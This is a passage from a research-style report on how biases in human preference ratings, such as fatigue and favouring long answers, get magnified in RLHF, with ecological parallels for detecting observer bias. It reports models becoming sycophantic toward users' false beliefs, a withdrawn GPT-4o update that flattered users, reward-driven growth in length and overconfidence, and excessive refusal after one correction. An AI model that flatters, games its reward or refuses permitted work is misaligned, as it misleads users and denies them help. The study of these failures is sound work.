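Strain shifts the average by the same amount whether it affects raters independently or all at once. But if colleagues share conditions, their votes contain less independent information. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the votes contain about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters, but shared conditions are plausible, since The Nation (2025) reported an estimate that Google may rely on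 as many as 12,000 AI workers through only seven to ten contractors.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The first is that raters' preference for validating answers grows with their total exposure to distressing content. The other four concern finished models:

- The comforting style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions.
- Models trained by different groups of raters under different conditions should differ most on such emotional prompts.
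- In reply to distressed users, affected models should spend much more of the answer on validation than on steering the user towards help.
- On borderline prompts, such as hints of suicidal thoughts, they should offer support more often than a standard refusal.

Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The other four could also come true if a company had deliberately trained its model to be warm towards unhappy users, which is a simpler explanation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list this alternative and acknowledge that the public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from ranking chatbot answers. The hypothesis would gain most support from a study that followed the same raters over time and randomly varied how much distressing material they saw.

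### Time limits and working conditions

A careful comparison takes several minutes. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) describes an experiment in which people needed 419 seconds on average to choose between two long answers to a difficult question. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories of about 450 words and rated them on six qualities, taking a median of 5.2 minutes per pair.

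Individual speeds varied widely. One rater's median was 108 seconds, which would mean reading 500 words a minute even if the ratings took no time. The researchers attribute the fastest pace to an English graduate who reads professionally, and that rater's speed stayed steady throughout. A rule that discarded all fast judgements could therefore remove some of the best ones. A change in a rater's pace is probably more informative than the pace itself, but it does not prove carelessness, since the Setswana students sped up most while their agreement was still high.

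Commercial raters often have less time. Workers who assessed answers from Google's chatbot Bard in 2023 sometimes had as little as three minutes for each, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*. In the Communications Workers of America survey of 160 data workers in the United States, more than half of those who were given an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and its respondents may not be typical.

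Personal accounts from 2026 describe similar pressure. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) recalls matching images, writing prompts and reviewing AI output against a timer. The software calculated performance from the time each task took and reassigned any task that ran over. In *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes a writer whose first project for Mercor vanished within days. She then received an offer on a Sunday evening to evaluate chatbot conversations, with a briefing 45 minutes after signing. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

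Other raters may be tired before they start. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the workforce includes people with full-time jobs who train AI in their off-hours. Many platforms pay by the task, so a worker who spends half as long on each task earns twice as much per hour. Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, reports that gig-style terms are spreading even to doctors and lawyers.

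These reports show that raters get rushed and exhausted, but not how either affects their choices. The effect can depend on the design of the rating form. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), raters who gave a score below the middle of the scale also had to point out specific problems. This kind of rule encourages raters to justify criticism, but it also gives those in a hurry a reason to score higher.

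*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports a randomised experiment that gives a rough idea of what time pressure does when an easy cue is available. People received advice from an AI system, with or without a timer on the screen. Without a timer, people who saw the advice from the start answered faster and over-relied on it more often than the others who received advice. With a timer, a group that received a mixture of early and late advice showed the same over-reliance and was less accurate than the other groups. People who saw the advice only afterwards relied on it less. The experiment is only an analogy for rating work, because an AI's advice is a much more explicit cue than the length of an answer.

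### Whether tired raters prefer longer answers

There is almost no direct evidence that fatigue makes raters favour longer or more heavily formatted answers in preference pairs. Studies of fatigue have mostly used other tasks, such as labelling tweets, and studies of length have recorded which answer won but not how long the rater had been working. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, in its summary of earlier research, lists the preference for length and the tendency of judgements to change from one occasion to the next as separate findings.

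Fatigue could make raters favor longer answers or shorter ones. A tired rater who skims may take length as a sign of care, but one who still tries to read both answers may resent the longer one. Headings and lists make an answer easier to skim, so fatigue might increase the preference for formatting while reducing the preference for length.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could test whether raters favor longer answers more as a session goes on. Researchers would prepare pairs of equally good answers that differ in length, mix them into ordinary work in a different random order for each rater, and compare choices from the beginning and end of a session. If raters chose the longer answer 50% of the time early and 60% late, about 400 choices from each period would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A rise to 54% would take about 2,400 from each for the same chance. These sample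 sizes are for independent choices, and the experiment would need somewhat more if each rater judged many pairs.

Existing preference data are harder to use for this purpose. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that timestamps are often available, but identifiers for individual raters are less reliable, and records of breaks, workload and earlier tasks are usually missing. Without this information, an analyst cannot tell whether a label given at 11 p.m. was for the rater's first comparison of the day or the two-hundredth.

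## What happens when a model is optimised against a biased reward

In the example of tired raters, the reward model scored the longer of two equally good answers 0.41 higher, because raters had chosen it 60% of the time. This bias is mild, but a policy trained against this reward can end up giving the longer answer almost every time.

### How optimisation magnifies a small gap

In RLHF, the training program raises the policy's average reward but subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before this stage. The charge is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's. Without the charge, the policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if that answer were nonsense that the reward model happened to overrate. The policy that best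 balances reward against the charge has an exact formula:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the reference policy and r is the reward. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", because the values must be scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A small β penalises departures from the reference policy less, so the reward has more influence.

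Optimisation multiplies the odds between any two answers by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. With a gap of 0.41 in favour of the longer answer and a β of 0.1, the factor is about 58. If the reference policy was equally likely to give either answer, the optimised policy gives the longer one 98% of the time.

The raters preferred the longer answer 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Optimisation raises these odds to the power 1/β, so the policy would give the longer answer 60% of the time at a β of 1, 69% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. At a β of 0.1, the 53% in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example of distressed raters would become 77%. DPO has the same optimal policy, so it magnifies a preference in the same way.

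Optimisation also magnifies differences in quality. If the shorter of two answers is better by 1, its reward is still 0.59 higher after the length bonus, and the policy prefers it by more than 300 to 1. The bonus therefore changes which answer the policy prefers only when the two are close in quality. But a language model can word the same content in many ways, so almost every prompt has answers of nearly equal quality.

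The policy can also move well beyond the reference policy's usual range. Suppose the reward rises by 0.41 for every extra 100 words, and the lengths of the reference policy's answers follow a bell curve centred on 200 words with a standard deviation of 50. The formula shifts the average length by the reward per word times the variance, divided by β. Here the shift is about 100 words, so the new average of about 300 words is longer than about 98% of the reference policy's answers.

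These figures describe the optimum, which real training may not reach. They also depend on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The same β can therefore produce strong optimisation in one project and weak optimisation in another.

### Growth in length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of a policy's gain in reward during training comes from the length of its answers. They trained Llama-7B, a small model of the time, on three datasets. Its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT (general questions with human judgements), from 203 to 257 on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD (conversations with artificial preference labels).

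Singhal and colleagues then sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each band. Gains within bands made up 53% of the total reward gain on Stack Exchange, 27% on RLCD and only 2% on WebGPT. The rest came from the shift to longer answers. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because the answers before and after training barely overlapped in length. When they tripled the penalty for departing from the reference policy, which kept the answers shorter, the figure rose to 15%.

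They also trained a policy on a reward that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, language models standing in for human raters preferred this policy's answers to the starting model's in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. The judges may have favoured longer answers, but that cannot fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than the length-trained policy did (141 tokens against 118), but won only 48% of the time.

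Answers can grow longer even when no human preferences are involved. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, summarise an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) in which a model graded answers against checklists. The checklists put about 90% of their weight on things an answer should contain rather than things it should avoid, and answers grew longer during training. Judges without the checklists rated the trained model higher only for completeness, and lower for factual correctness and overall quality. These results come from a single training run.

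Optimisation does not always make answers much longer. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiments, the answers of a policy trained with a recent reward model grew only from 192 to 204 tokens. The short training, the 256-token cap on answers and the developers' efforts to remove the reward model's preference for length may each have limited the growth.

### Growth in agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) Suppose a prompt states such a belief, and a share p of the reference policy's answers agree with it. After optimisation, the share is

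p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones. Agreement rises whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly disappears if the reference policy is so confident that it rarely agrees. Strong optimisation weakens that protection. For example, if m₁ is 58 times m₀, the share of responses that agree rises from 1% to 37%.

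The average reward can also be misleading. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 90% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10%, perhaps the most eloquent, score 1.5. Agreeing answers average 0.15. If the reference policy agrees half the time, agreement falls to 33% at a β of 1 but rises to 94% at a β of 0.1, because the exponential then gives so much weight to the few highest scores.

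When optimisation is weak, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers does determine which of the two the model shifts towards. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters exactly, that gap equals the average log-odds with which they prefer the agreeing answer. Counting which answer usually wins can be misleading. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but reject it 99% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds still favour correction.

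Shapira and colleagues suspect the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. They have not tested this, but it would fit the finding that raters favoured agreement in HH-RLHF, where they wrote the prompts themselves, and not in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often agreement earns a higher reward by adding a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

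They then tested whether this gap predicts behaviour, using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. As N increased, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. The 30% to 40% figure is a weaker result, because a model instructed to agree may write more or less persuasively than one that agrees without instructions. In a separate comparison over all the prompts, a model trained with RLHF agreed with users' mistakes more often than its predecessor.

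### Two cases from deployed models

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the behaviour to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

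Changing only the weights on the reward signals can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores an agreeable answer 0.3 lower than a frank one, while user feedback scores it 0.5 higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the agreeable answer's combined score is 0.14 lower. With a β of 0.1, a policy that started out equally likely to give either answer ends up giving the agreeable one 20% of the time. If the two signals have equal weight, the agreeable answer scores 0.10 higher, and the policy gives it 73% of the time.

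The update generally did well in OpenAI's tests on prepared questions, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward signal and probably shared its bias. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

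OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports a less harmful habit in later models, which increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1. The habit was especially common under a personality setting called "Nerdy", which instructed the model to use playful language. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI compared training outputs with and without these words and found that one reward signal gave higher scores to answers that contained them, even when the answers were otherwise similar.

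ChatGPT's Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Mentions per response were nearly 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere. Further training then spread the habit to other settings. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal that had favoured creature words. Such words are a plausible cue for playfulness, but the finding doesn't show that human raters like them.

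### A length penalty with side effects

A developer who finds that a model's answers are too long can subtract a penalty for length from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues tested what else this changes. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, by having it write four answers to each prompt and favouring those that scored above the average of the four. They used penalties of 0, 4 and 8 reward points per 100 tokens and ran each version four times.

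| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. But on open questions, where the model had to produce its own answer and state its confidence, accuracy fell by 15 points under the larger penalty while confidence rose. Confidence also became a less reliable guide to which answers were correct. The model's tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user objected did not change significantly.

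Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which correcting one bias redirects the optimisation towards another feature. Confidence is a likely target because hedging takes words and reward models already score it lower. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, including the one used here, scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. When the correct answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

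The experiment shows the damage more clearly than its cause. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, from 24 to 43, but 15 of those points came from lower accuracy and only four from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not test directly whether the reward for confidence caused the change. The penalty may also have done far more than cancel a bias. Answers had hardly grown longer without it, and this reward model's scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with length among answers to the same general prompt.

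Other penalties have had different side effects. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied a length penalty to three other models and found that the remaining problem was excessive refusal. Developers therefore cannot assume that confidence is the only feature to watch.

### Why a test on fixed answers can miss the problem

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. They might confirm that its scores no longer follow length and that it still ranks good answers above bad ones. But the trained policy writes new answers, in which length may correlate differently with other features.

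Lamparth and colleagues derive the size of the side effect for a simplified case, in which the features of answers follow bell curves and the reward is a weighted sum of them. If the reward gave a points per unit of length, removing that term changes the average of another feature by

−a × (covariance of that feature with length) / β

The covariance measures how far two features rise and fall together in the reference policy's answers. In the earlier example, the reward for length was 0.41 points per 100 words, length had a standard deviation of 50 words, and β was 0.1. Suppose longer answers tend to be more hedged, so that confidence has a correlation of −0.3 with length, and that confidence has a standard deviation of 10 points. Removing the reward for length then raises confidence by about 6 points. In another model, whose long answers contain padding instead of hedges, the correlation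 might be zero, and confidence would not change. The reward model, the correction and the fixed test set could be identical in both cases, so the test would give the same result.

Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases that differ only in the reference policy. Every measurement on the fixed answers is therefore the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer. After optimisation, each case ends in a different outcome from the following table.

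| True quality of the policy's answers | Other irrelevant features stay the same | Another irrelevant feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No visible effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The four outcomes are successful mitigation, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection. The outcome can also depend on which answers the developer used to estimate the bias, for example whether people or a model judged them.

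Tests that only rank answers also miss changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves all the scores, every ranking stays the same, but the policy behaves as if β had doubled. In the running example, the odds for the longer answer would drop from 58:1 to less than 8:1, although the raters' preference had not changed.

The proof shows that fixed tests are inconclusive, but they can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained policies against ten reward models of varying accuracy. Accuracy on a standard fixed test had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning.

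A correction can also reduce bias on the measure used to test it but fail to do so when the reward model is used to select answers. Lamparth and colleagues applied one published method to five reward models. When answers to many different prompts were pooled, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But selection compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. When each reward model chose the best of 64 answers, the corrected version did worse than the original for two models, better for two and about the same for one, though all the differences were under two percentage points.

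### What developers have measured, and what they could measure

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough to show that the correction worked. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence came from the review's own tests. Twelve reported better answers from the optimised policy but did not adequately check for side effects. The other 13 either did not measure how the correction affected the policy's quality or did not separate its effect from that of other changes. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence. Many of these corrections may still have worked, but the published results cannot rule out substitution.

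To find out how a correction changes a model's answers, a developer has to optimise a policy against both the original and the corrected reward, using best-of-N selection or a short training run, and compare the results. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence, sycophancy and true quality. OpenAI's trial suggests that a judge who shares the reward model's preferences would not help measure quality. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend using at least two starting models, because the side effects depend on the reference policy, and reporting how much the correction changes the spread of the scores.

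If quality falls, the developer can repeat the test with a weaker correction. If quality improves at half strength, the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction has probably removed something useful, such as the detail that made some longer answers better. Even a good result covers only the features the developer measured. A test of length, confidence and sycophancy would not have revealed the excessive refusals that Miao and colleagues found.

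## How ecologists detect observer bias, and the same checks on preference data

Developers often discover a habit in their data only after a trained model has exaggerated it, while ecologists look for habits in the records themselves. Ecologists call the distortion caused by where observers go, what they notice and what they choose to report "observer bias", and they have measured it in collections of millions of records.

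### Where, when and what people record

A herbarium is a collection of dried plants, each labelled with the place, date and collector. Daru, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Widespread sampling biases in herbaria revealed from large-scale digitization*, analysed about 4.6 million specimens from Australia, South Africa and New England. In all three regions, more than half of the specimens came from within 2 km of a road, and specimens were closer to roads than random points would be. Botanists also preferred places near a herbarium. Distance to the nearest one explained 45% of the variation in the number of specimens per site in Australia, 29% in South Africa and 12% in New England. Distance to a road explained almost none of this variation, so roads seem to influence where botanists stop but not how much they collect there.

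Ecologists can't assume that a bias toward easily reached places, measured in one area, will hold in another. *Documenting biodiversity with digital data* compared herbarium specimens with records from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post photographs of wildlife. The specimens came from closer to roads than the photographs did in two fairly urban areas, but from farther away in the most remote area.

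A few people supply a large share of specimens and wildlife records. In Australia, 2% of collectors gathered more than half of the specimens, and one of them, A. C. Beauglehole, gathered 46,728. In New England, 3.2% of collectors gathered half of the specimens, and in South Africa, 9.5% did. *Patterns of contribution to citizen science biodiversity projects* (Boakes, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2016) reports that four people supplied over 10% of a database of 1.1 million wildlife records from London, while about 35% of its 7,715 recorders submitted a single record.

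Daru and colleagues suspect that the preferences of the biggest collectors shaped whole collections. They also report that these collectors gathered the most species, and conclude that most of them were not specialists. But anyone who picks tens of thousands of plants will collect many species, so a high species count does not rule out strong preferences.

Volunteers record more on their days off. *Something for the weekend?* (Sparks, Huber and Tryjanowski, 2008) found that 44% of more than 14,000 records of bird migration in the UK came from weekends, which make up 28.6% of the week. *Why do queen bumblebees emerge from hibernation during weekends?* (Díaz-Calafat and Luna-Santamaría, 2025) found a smaller excess in 1.2 million volunteer records of bumblebees, with 33% from weekends in Europe and 32% in North America. Only 22% of museum specimens in Europe and 15% in North America came from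 weekends, presumably because many of their collectors gathered them as part of their jobs.

Such a habit can affect scientific conclusions. Díaz-Calafat and Luna-Santamaría tested whether one common European bumblebee species had been emerging from hibernation earlier over the years. The first sightings did move earlier (p = 0.037), but the trend was no longer significant once the model accounted for the day of the week (p = 0.58). The trend was also not significant in a model that distinguished only weekends from weekdays, but that model fitted the data far worse than the uncorrected one. Adding a variable should not make the fit worse, so the day-of-the-week model is the better evidence.

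The evidence that volunteers also favour showy or rare species is mixed. Callaghan, Poore and colleagues (2021), in *Large-bodied birds are over-represented in unstructured citizen science data*, compared iNaturalist with eBird, a project in which birdwatchers submit lists of the species they found on an outing. For 507 species in the United States, they predicted the number of iNaturalist records from the number of eBird records. Large birds and birds that live in flocks had more iNaturalist records than predicted, as did common birds, though less clearly. Bright colours made no difference. Boakes and colleagues also found that colour had no effect on bird records, and that birds that are common and easy to identify were recorded more often.

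Appearance may matter more among insects. *Maximizing citizen scientists' contribution to automated species recognition* reports that butterflies and moths were the most over-represented group in the Norwegian records it examined, and flies the most under-represented. Rarity can make a species either over- or under-represented. Botanists under-collected threatened species in all three regions that Daru and colleagues studied, where rules often restrict picking them, but *Quantifying error in occurrence data* cites research that found rare species over-represented in natural history collections.

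### Logging effort and identity

If a database contains ten sightings of a butterfly from June and two from March, either the butterflies or the recorders may have been more active in June. Chapman (2015) points out that many studies of seasonal timing use the raw dates, which mix butterfly activity with recorder activity. An ecologist can separate the two only if someone logged how much people searched each month.

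eBird asks for this information with every list. Kelling, Fink and colleagues (2015), in *Taking a ‘Big Data’ approach to data quality*, name seven items, each of which has a rough counterpart in preference data.

| What eBird records | Counterpart in preference data |
|---|---|
| Observer | An anonymous code for the rater, and the recruitment wave |
| Location | The source of the prompt and the models that wrote the answers |
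| Time spent searching | Time spent on the pair |
| Distance travelled | How far the rater scrolled, and any sources the rater opened |
| Number of birds of each species | Strength of the preference |
| Number of people in the party | Number of raters, and whether they conferred |
| Whether the list is complete | Pairs that raters skipped or the company discarded |

eBird lists also carry a date and starting time, which correspond to a pair's date and its position in the rater's session.

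When a birdwatcher lists only highlights, an ecologist can't tell whether a missing species went undetected or was left out, as they could with a complete list. Preference data have the same problem when a company leaves out undecided votes (the last row of the table). Suppose raters see 1,000 pairs of equally good answers, declare 800 of them ties, and choose the longer answer in 120 of the other 200. Without the ties, the data show a 60% preference for longer answers. If each tie counts as half a vote for each answer, the preference is 52%.

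No one seems to have counted how many public preference datasets include each of these items, though Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that timestamps are more common than reliable rater codes. Verhoeven and colleagues chose PRISM and Community mainly because both describe their users in detail, with 77 items per person in PRISM and 28 in Community. PRISM also has a score for every answer, but Community records only which of four answers a person liked best, so the order of the other three is unknown.

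Even a dataset with names may not show which records came from the same person. Boakes and colleagues found that one London recorder often appeared under several versions of a name. Similarly, a rater who works for two vendors could have two ID codes, and an analyst would then mistake one person's habit for agreement between two people.

### Comparing records with a systematic survey

In a systematic survey, ecologists decide in advance where, when and how to search. Its errors therefore differ from those of casual records, so comparing the two can expose a bias that casual recorders share. The comparison can also show that a bias does little harm. Chapman cites a 2013 study that compared casual butterfly records with population monitoring and found that the average date of the casual records was a good guide to the peak of the flight season.

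Callaghan and colleagues measured how iNaturalist differs from eBird, but eBird users choose where to go, so their records may not match the actual bird population. The comparison would not reveal a habit common to both groups of volunteers. A developer who checks human votes against an AI judge has the same problem if the judge learned from similar votes.

The counterpart for preference data is to have experts rejudge a random sample of pairs, with enough time to check every claim. Suppose the sample contains 400 pairs in which one answer is clearly longer. The original raters chose the longer answer in 248 of them (62%), and the experts chose it in 212 (53%). The two groups disagreed on 100 pairs, with the raters choosing the longer answer in 68 and the experts choosing it in 32.

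If neither group leaned towards length more than the other, the disagreements would split about evenly. The test statistic is (68 − 32) / √100 = 3.6, a value very unlikely to arise by chance. The 300 pairs on which they agreed don't affect it. The experts' 53% doesn't necessarily show bias, since the longer answers may have been slightly better. The developer needs the original votes for this check and a sample from everything the raters saw, including any pairs the company later removed.

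### Estimating each observer's skill

Kelling, Johnston and colleagues (2015), in *Can Observation Skills of Citizen Scientists Be Estimated Using Species Accumulation Curves?*, estimated skill from how quickly people find new species. A birdwatcher's list grows fast at first and then levels off, because any place has a limited number of species. The researchers fitted this curve to about 826,000 eBird lists from six regions of the United States:

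log(expected number of species) = a + b × hours + c × √hours + effects of season, habitat, distance and other conditions

The values of a and b differ between observers. To compare them, Kelling and colleagues used the fitted curves to predict how many species each observer would report on the same outing, a one-hour walk of 1 km starting at 7 a.m. on 1 September.

The top and bottom quarters of observers reported conspicuous birds such as blue jays at similar rates. They differed most on gulls, which are hard to tell apart, and on birds that people usually identify by sound. All the known experts the researchers looked up were in the top quarter. People found species faster as they submitted more lists. The researchers also built 120 models to predict whether a list would include a particular species. Adding the observer's skill score made 93% of them better at ranking lists with the species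 above lists without it.

The score depends on what people report, so someone who guesses freely could appear skilled. Kelling and colleagues rely on eBird's reviewers to catch false sightings.

Because raters don't produce a list that an analyst can count, a developer could insert known errors into some answers and record how many each rater catches and how long it takes. A rater who catches 30% of the errors in a minute and 70% in five minutes is evidently checking, while one who catches 30% however long they spend may be judging by appearance.

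This takes more data than the bird version, because an hour's walk can yield dozens of species while a preference pair yields one choice. If a rater picks the better answer 75% of the time, an estimate of their accuracy from 100 test pairs has a standard error of about four percentage points. That is precise enough to spot very poor raters but not to rank the rest. Agreement with the majority would be easier to measure, but it would favor raters who share the majority's habits. The check requires rater codes, time spent and some pairs with a verified answer.

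Ecologists also estimate how much of the variation in their records comes from observers. *Forecasting biodiversity in breeding birds using best practices* (Harris, Taylor and White, 2018) did this for 34,494 annual surveys from the North American Breeding Bird Survey, in which volunteers count birds at 50 stops along a fixed route. Differences between routes explained 70% of the variation in the number of species recorded, and differences between observers explained 21%. Some routes had several observers over the years, which made it possible to separate the two effects. Correcting for observers generally improved forecasts, mainly on a few routes where a change of observer had caused a sudden jump in the number of species recorded.

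For preference data, an analyst can give each rater a separate weight for length:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(q_A − q_B + w × (length of A − length of B))

Here q is quality and w is the rater's own weight. If w varies widely between raters, the habit is personal, and the data depend on which rater was assigned which pairs. But if every rater has the same large w, the variation between raters is zero even though the bias is strong. Harris and colleagues' 21% has the same limitation, because it measures how observers differ from one another and not how many species they all miss.

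### First-year and ageing effects

Volunteers in the Breeding Bird Survey often detect fewer birds in their first year on a route than later, so a stable population will seem to grow as the observer settles in. Analysts already allow for this, but they did not usually allow for slower changes in the same observer. Farmer, Leonard and colleagues (2014) investigated those changes in *Observer aging and long-term avian survey data quality*.

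An observer gets a year older with every annual survey, so falling counts may mean worse hearing or fewer birds. Farmer and colleagues therefore compared observers in the same region who had started at different times. If birds are disappearing, newcomers' counts should fall too. The researchers left out each observer's first year on a route and used only series of counts spanning at least ten years.

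Counts fell as observers' length of service increased in groups covering 59 of the 64 species, by 34% to 67% over 39 years of service. The estimates for the longest service are uncertain because few people served that long. In a separate bird atlas of Ontario, observers over 50 were less likely than those under 40 to detect 13 of 43 species, and were not clearly more likely to detect any species.

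Farmer and colleagues expected hearing loss to affect high-pitched songs most, but the largest fall was for two species with low, varied songs. They suggest that memory, eyesight or speed of thought may also play a part. The comparison therefore detected a change in observers but did not establish its cause.

A rater's experience also increases with the date. The three students who labelled Setswana tweets all started at the same time, so nobody can tell from their labels whether the students or the tweets changed. A company that hires raters in stages can give new and experienced raters the same pairs in the same week. If the new raters choose the longer answer 62% of the time and the experienced raters 54%, the difference can't be due to the material.

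Experience may still not be the cause, because raters who relied on length may have left or been dismissed. Following the same people over time, as Farmer and colleagues did, avoids this problem. Both comparisons need a rater code, the date of each judgement and its place in the rater's whole history. Buyers often discard more of the early batches, which resembles leaving out the first year but does nothing about habits that develop later.

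### Blind and non-blind scoring

A scientist who knows which animals received a treatment may see the expected improvement in them. In blind scoring, the person taking the measurements doesn't know which group each subject is in. Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, found that non-blind studies tended to report larger effects and more significant results. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* cites an analysis of animal experiments on multiple sclerosis in which effects on behaviour were about 40% larger without blinding.

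Laboratories that skip blinding may also be less careful in other ways, so these gaps do not measure the effect of blinding alone. In *Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results*, a study of nerve cells in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, the same assessor measured the material both blind and unblinded, and found a significant difference between the groups only when they knew which group was which. But the raw measurements were similar in the two conditions, and a small shift can be enough to change whether a result is significant.

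The bias also matters less when the true effect is large. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition* concludes that most non-blind experiments on how animals treat strangers from other nests are probably still right, because the effect was much larger than the gap between blind and non-blind studies.

A developer can hide from raters which model wrote an answer and which version the company hopes will win, but raters may still recognise a model by its style. The developer can also show half of the raters the original answers and the other half the same words as plain text. Suppose answers with lists win 65% of 1,000 votes when raters see the formatting and 57% of 1,000 when they don't. The eight-point difference is nearly four times its standard error, so the layout influenced the votes.

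This test keeps the ordinary comparison between two different answers, unlike a test with counterfactual pairs. The developer has to record which version each rater saw. Some of the eight points may reflect a real benefit, since a list can be easier to follow. Length is harder to study this way because nobody can hide it without removing content.

### A search for collector effects in two preference datasets

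Verhoeven and colleagues used 25 reward models per dataset in an experiment that resembles an ecologist's search for the influence of particular collectors. They included or excluded all of a user's judgements together, so that a model couldn't learn a person's taste from some pairs and apply it to others in the test. A pair's memorisation score is how much training on that pair raises the probability the models give to the user's choice, so a rise from 0.4 to 0.9 gives a score of 0.5.

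PRISM supplied about 58,000 pairs. Community supplied 137,000 from about 770 English-speaking users in India and the United States. A single model wrote all the answers in Community, so which model wrote an answer could be a cue only in PRISM.

The researchers described each answer by 84 features, such as its length and emotional tone, and added what the datasets recorded about users and models. They then trained a small neural network to predict the memorisation scores and calculated how much each group of features contributed to the predictions.

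| Group of features | Average contribution, PRISM | Average contribution, Community |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the answer | 0.45 | Does not apply |
| Strength of the preference | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Traits of the user | 0.06 | 0.19 |

In PRISM, where authorship mattered most, the reward models ranked the language models much as the users did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85. When one model had written both answers, the reward models did considerably worse, even on pairs from their own training data, which suggests how much they had relied on authorship when the answers came from different models. They also had to memorise many cases in which users chose a very short answer, sometimes a single word.

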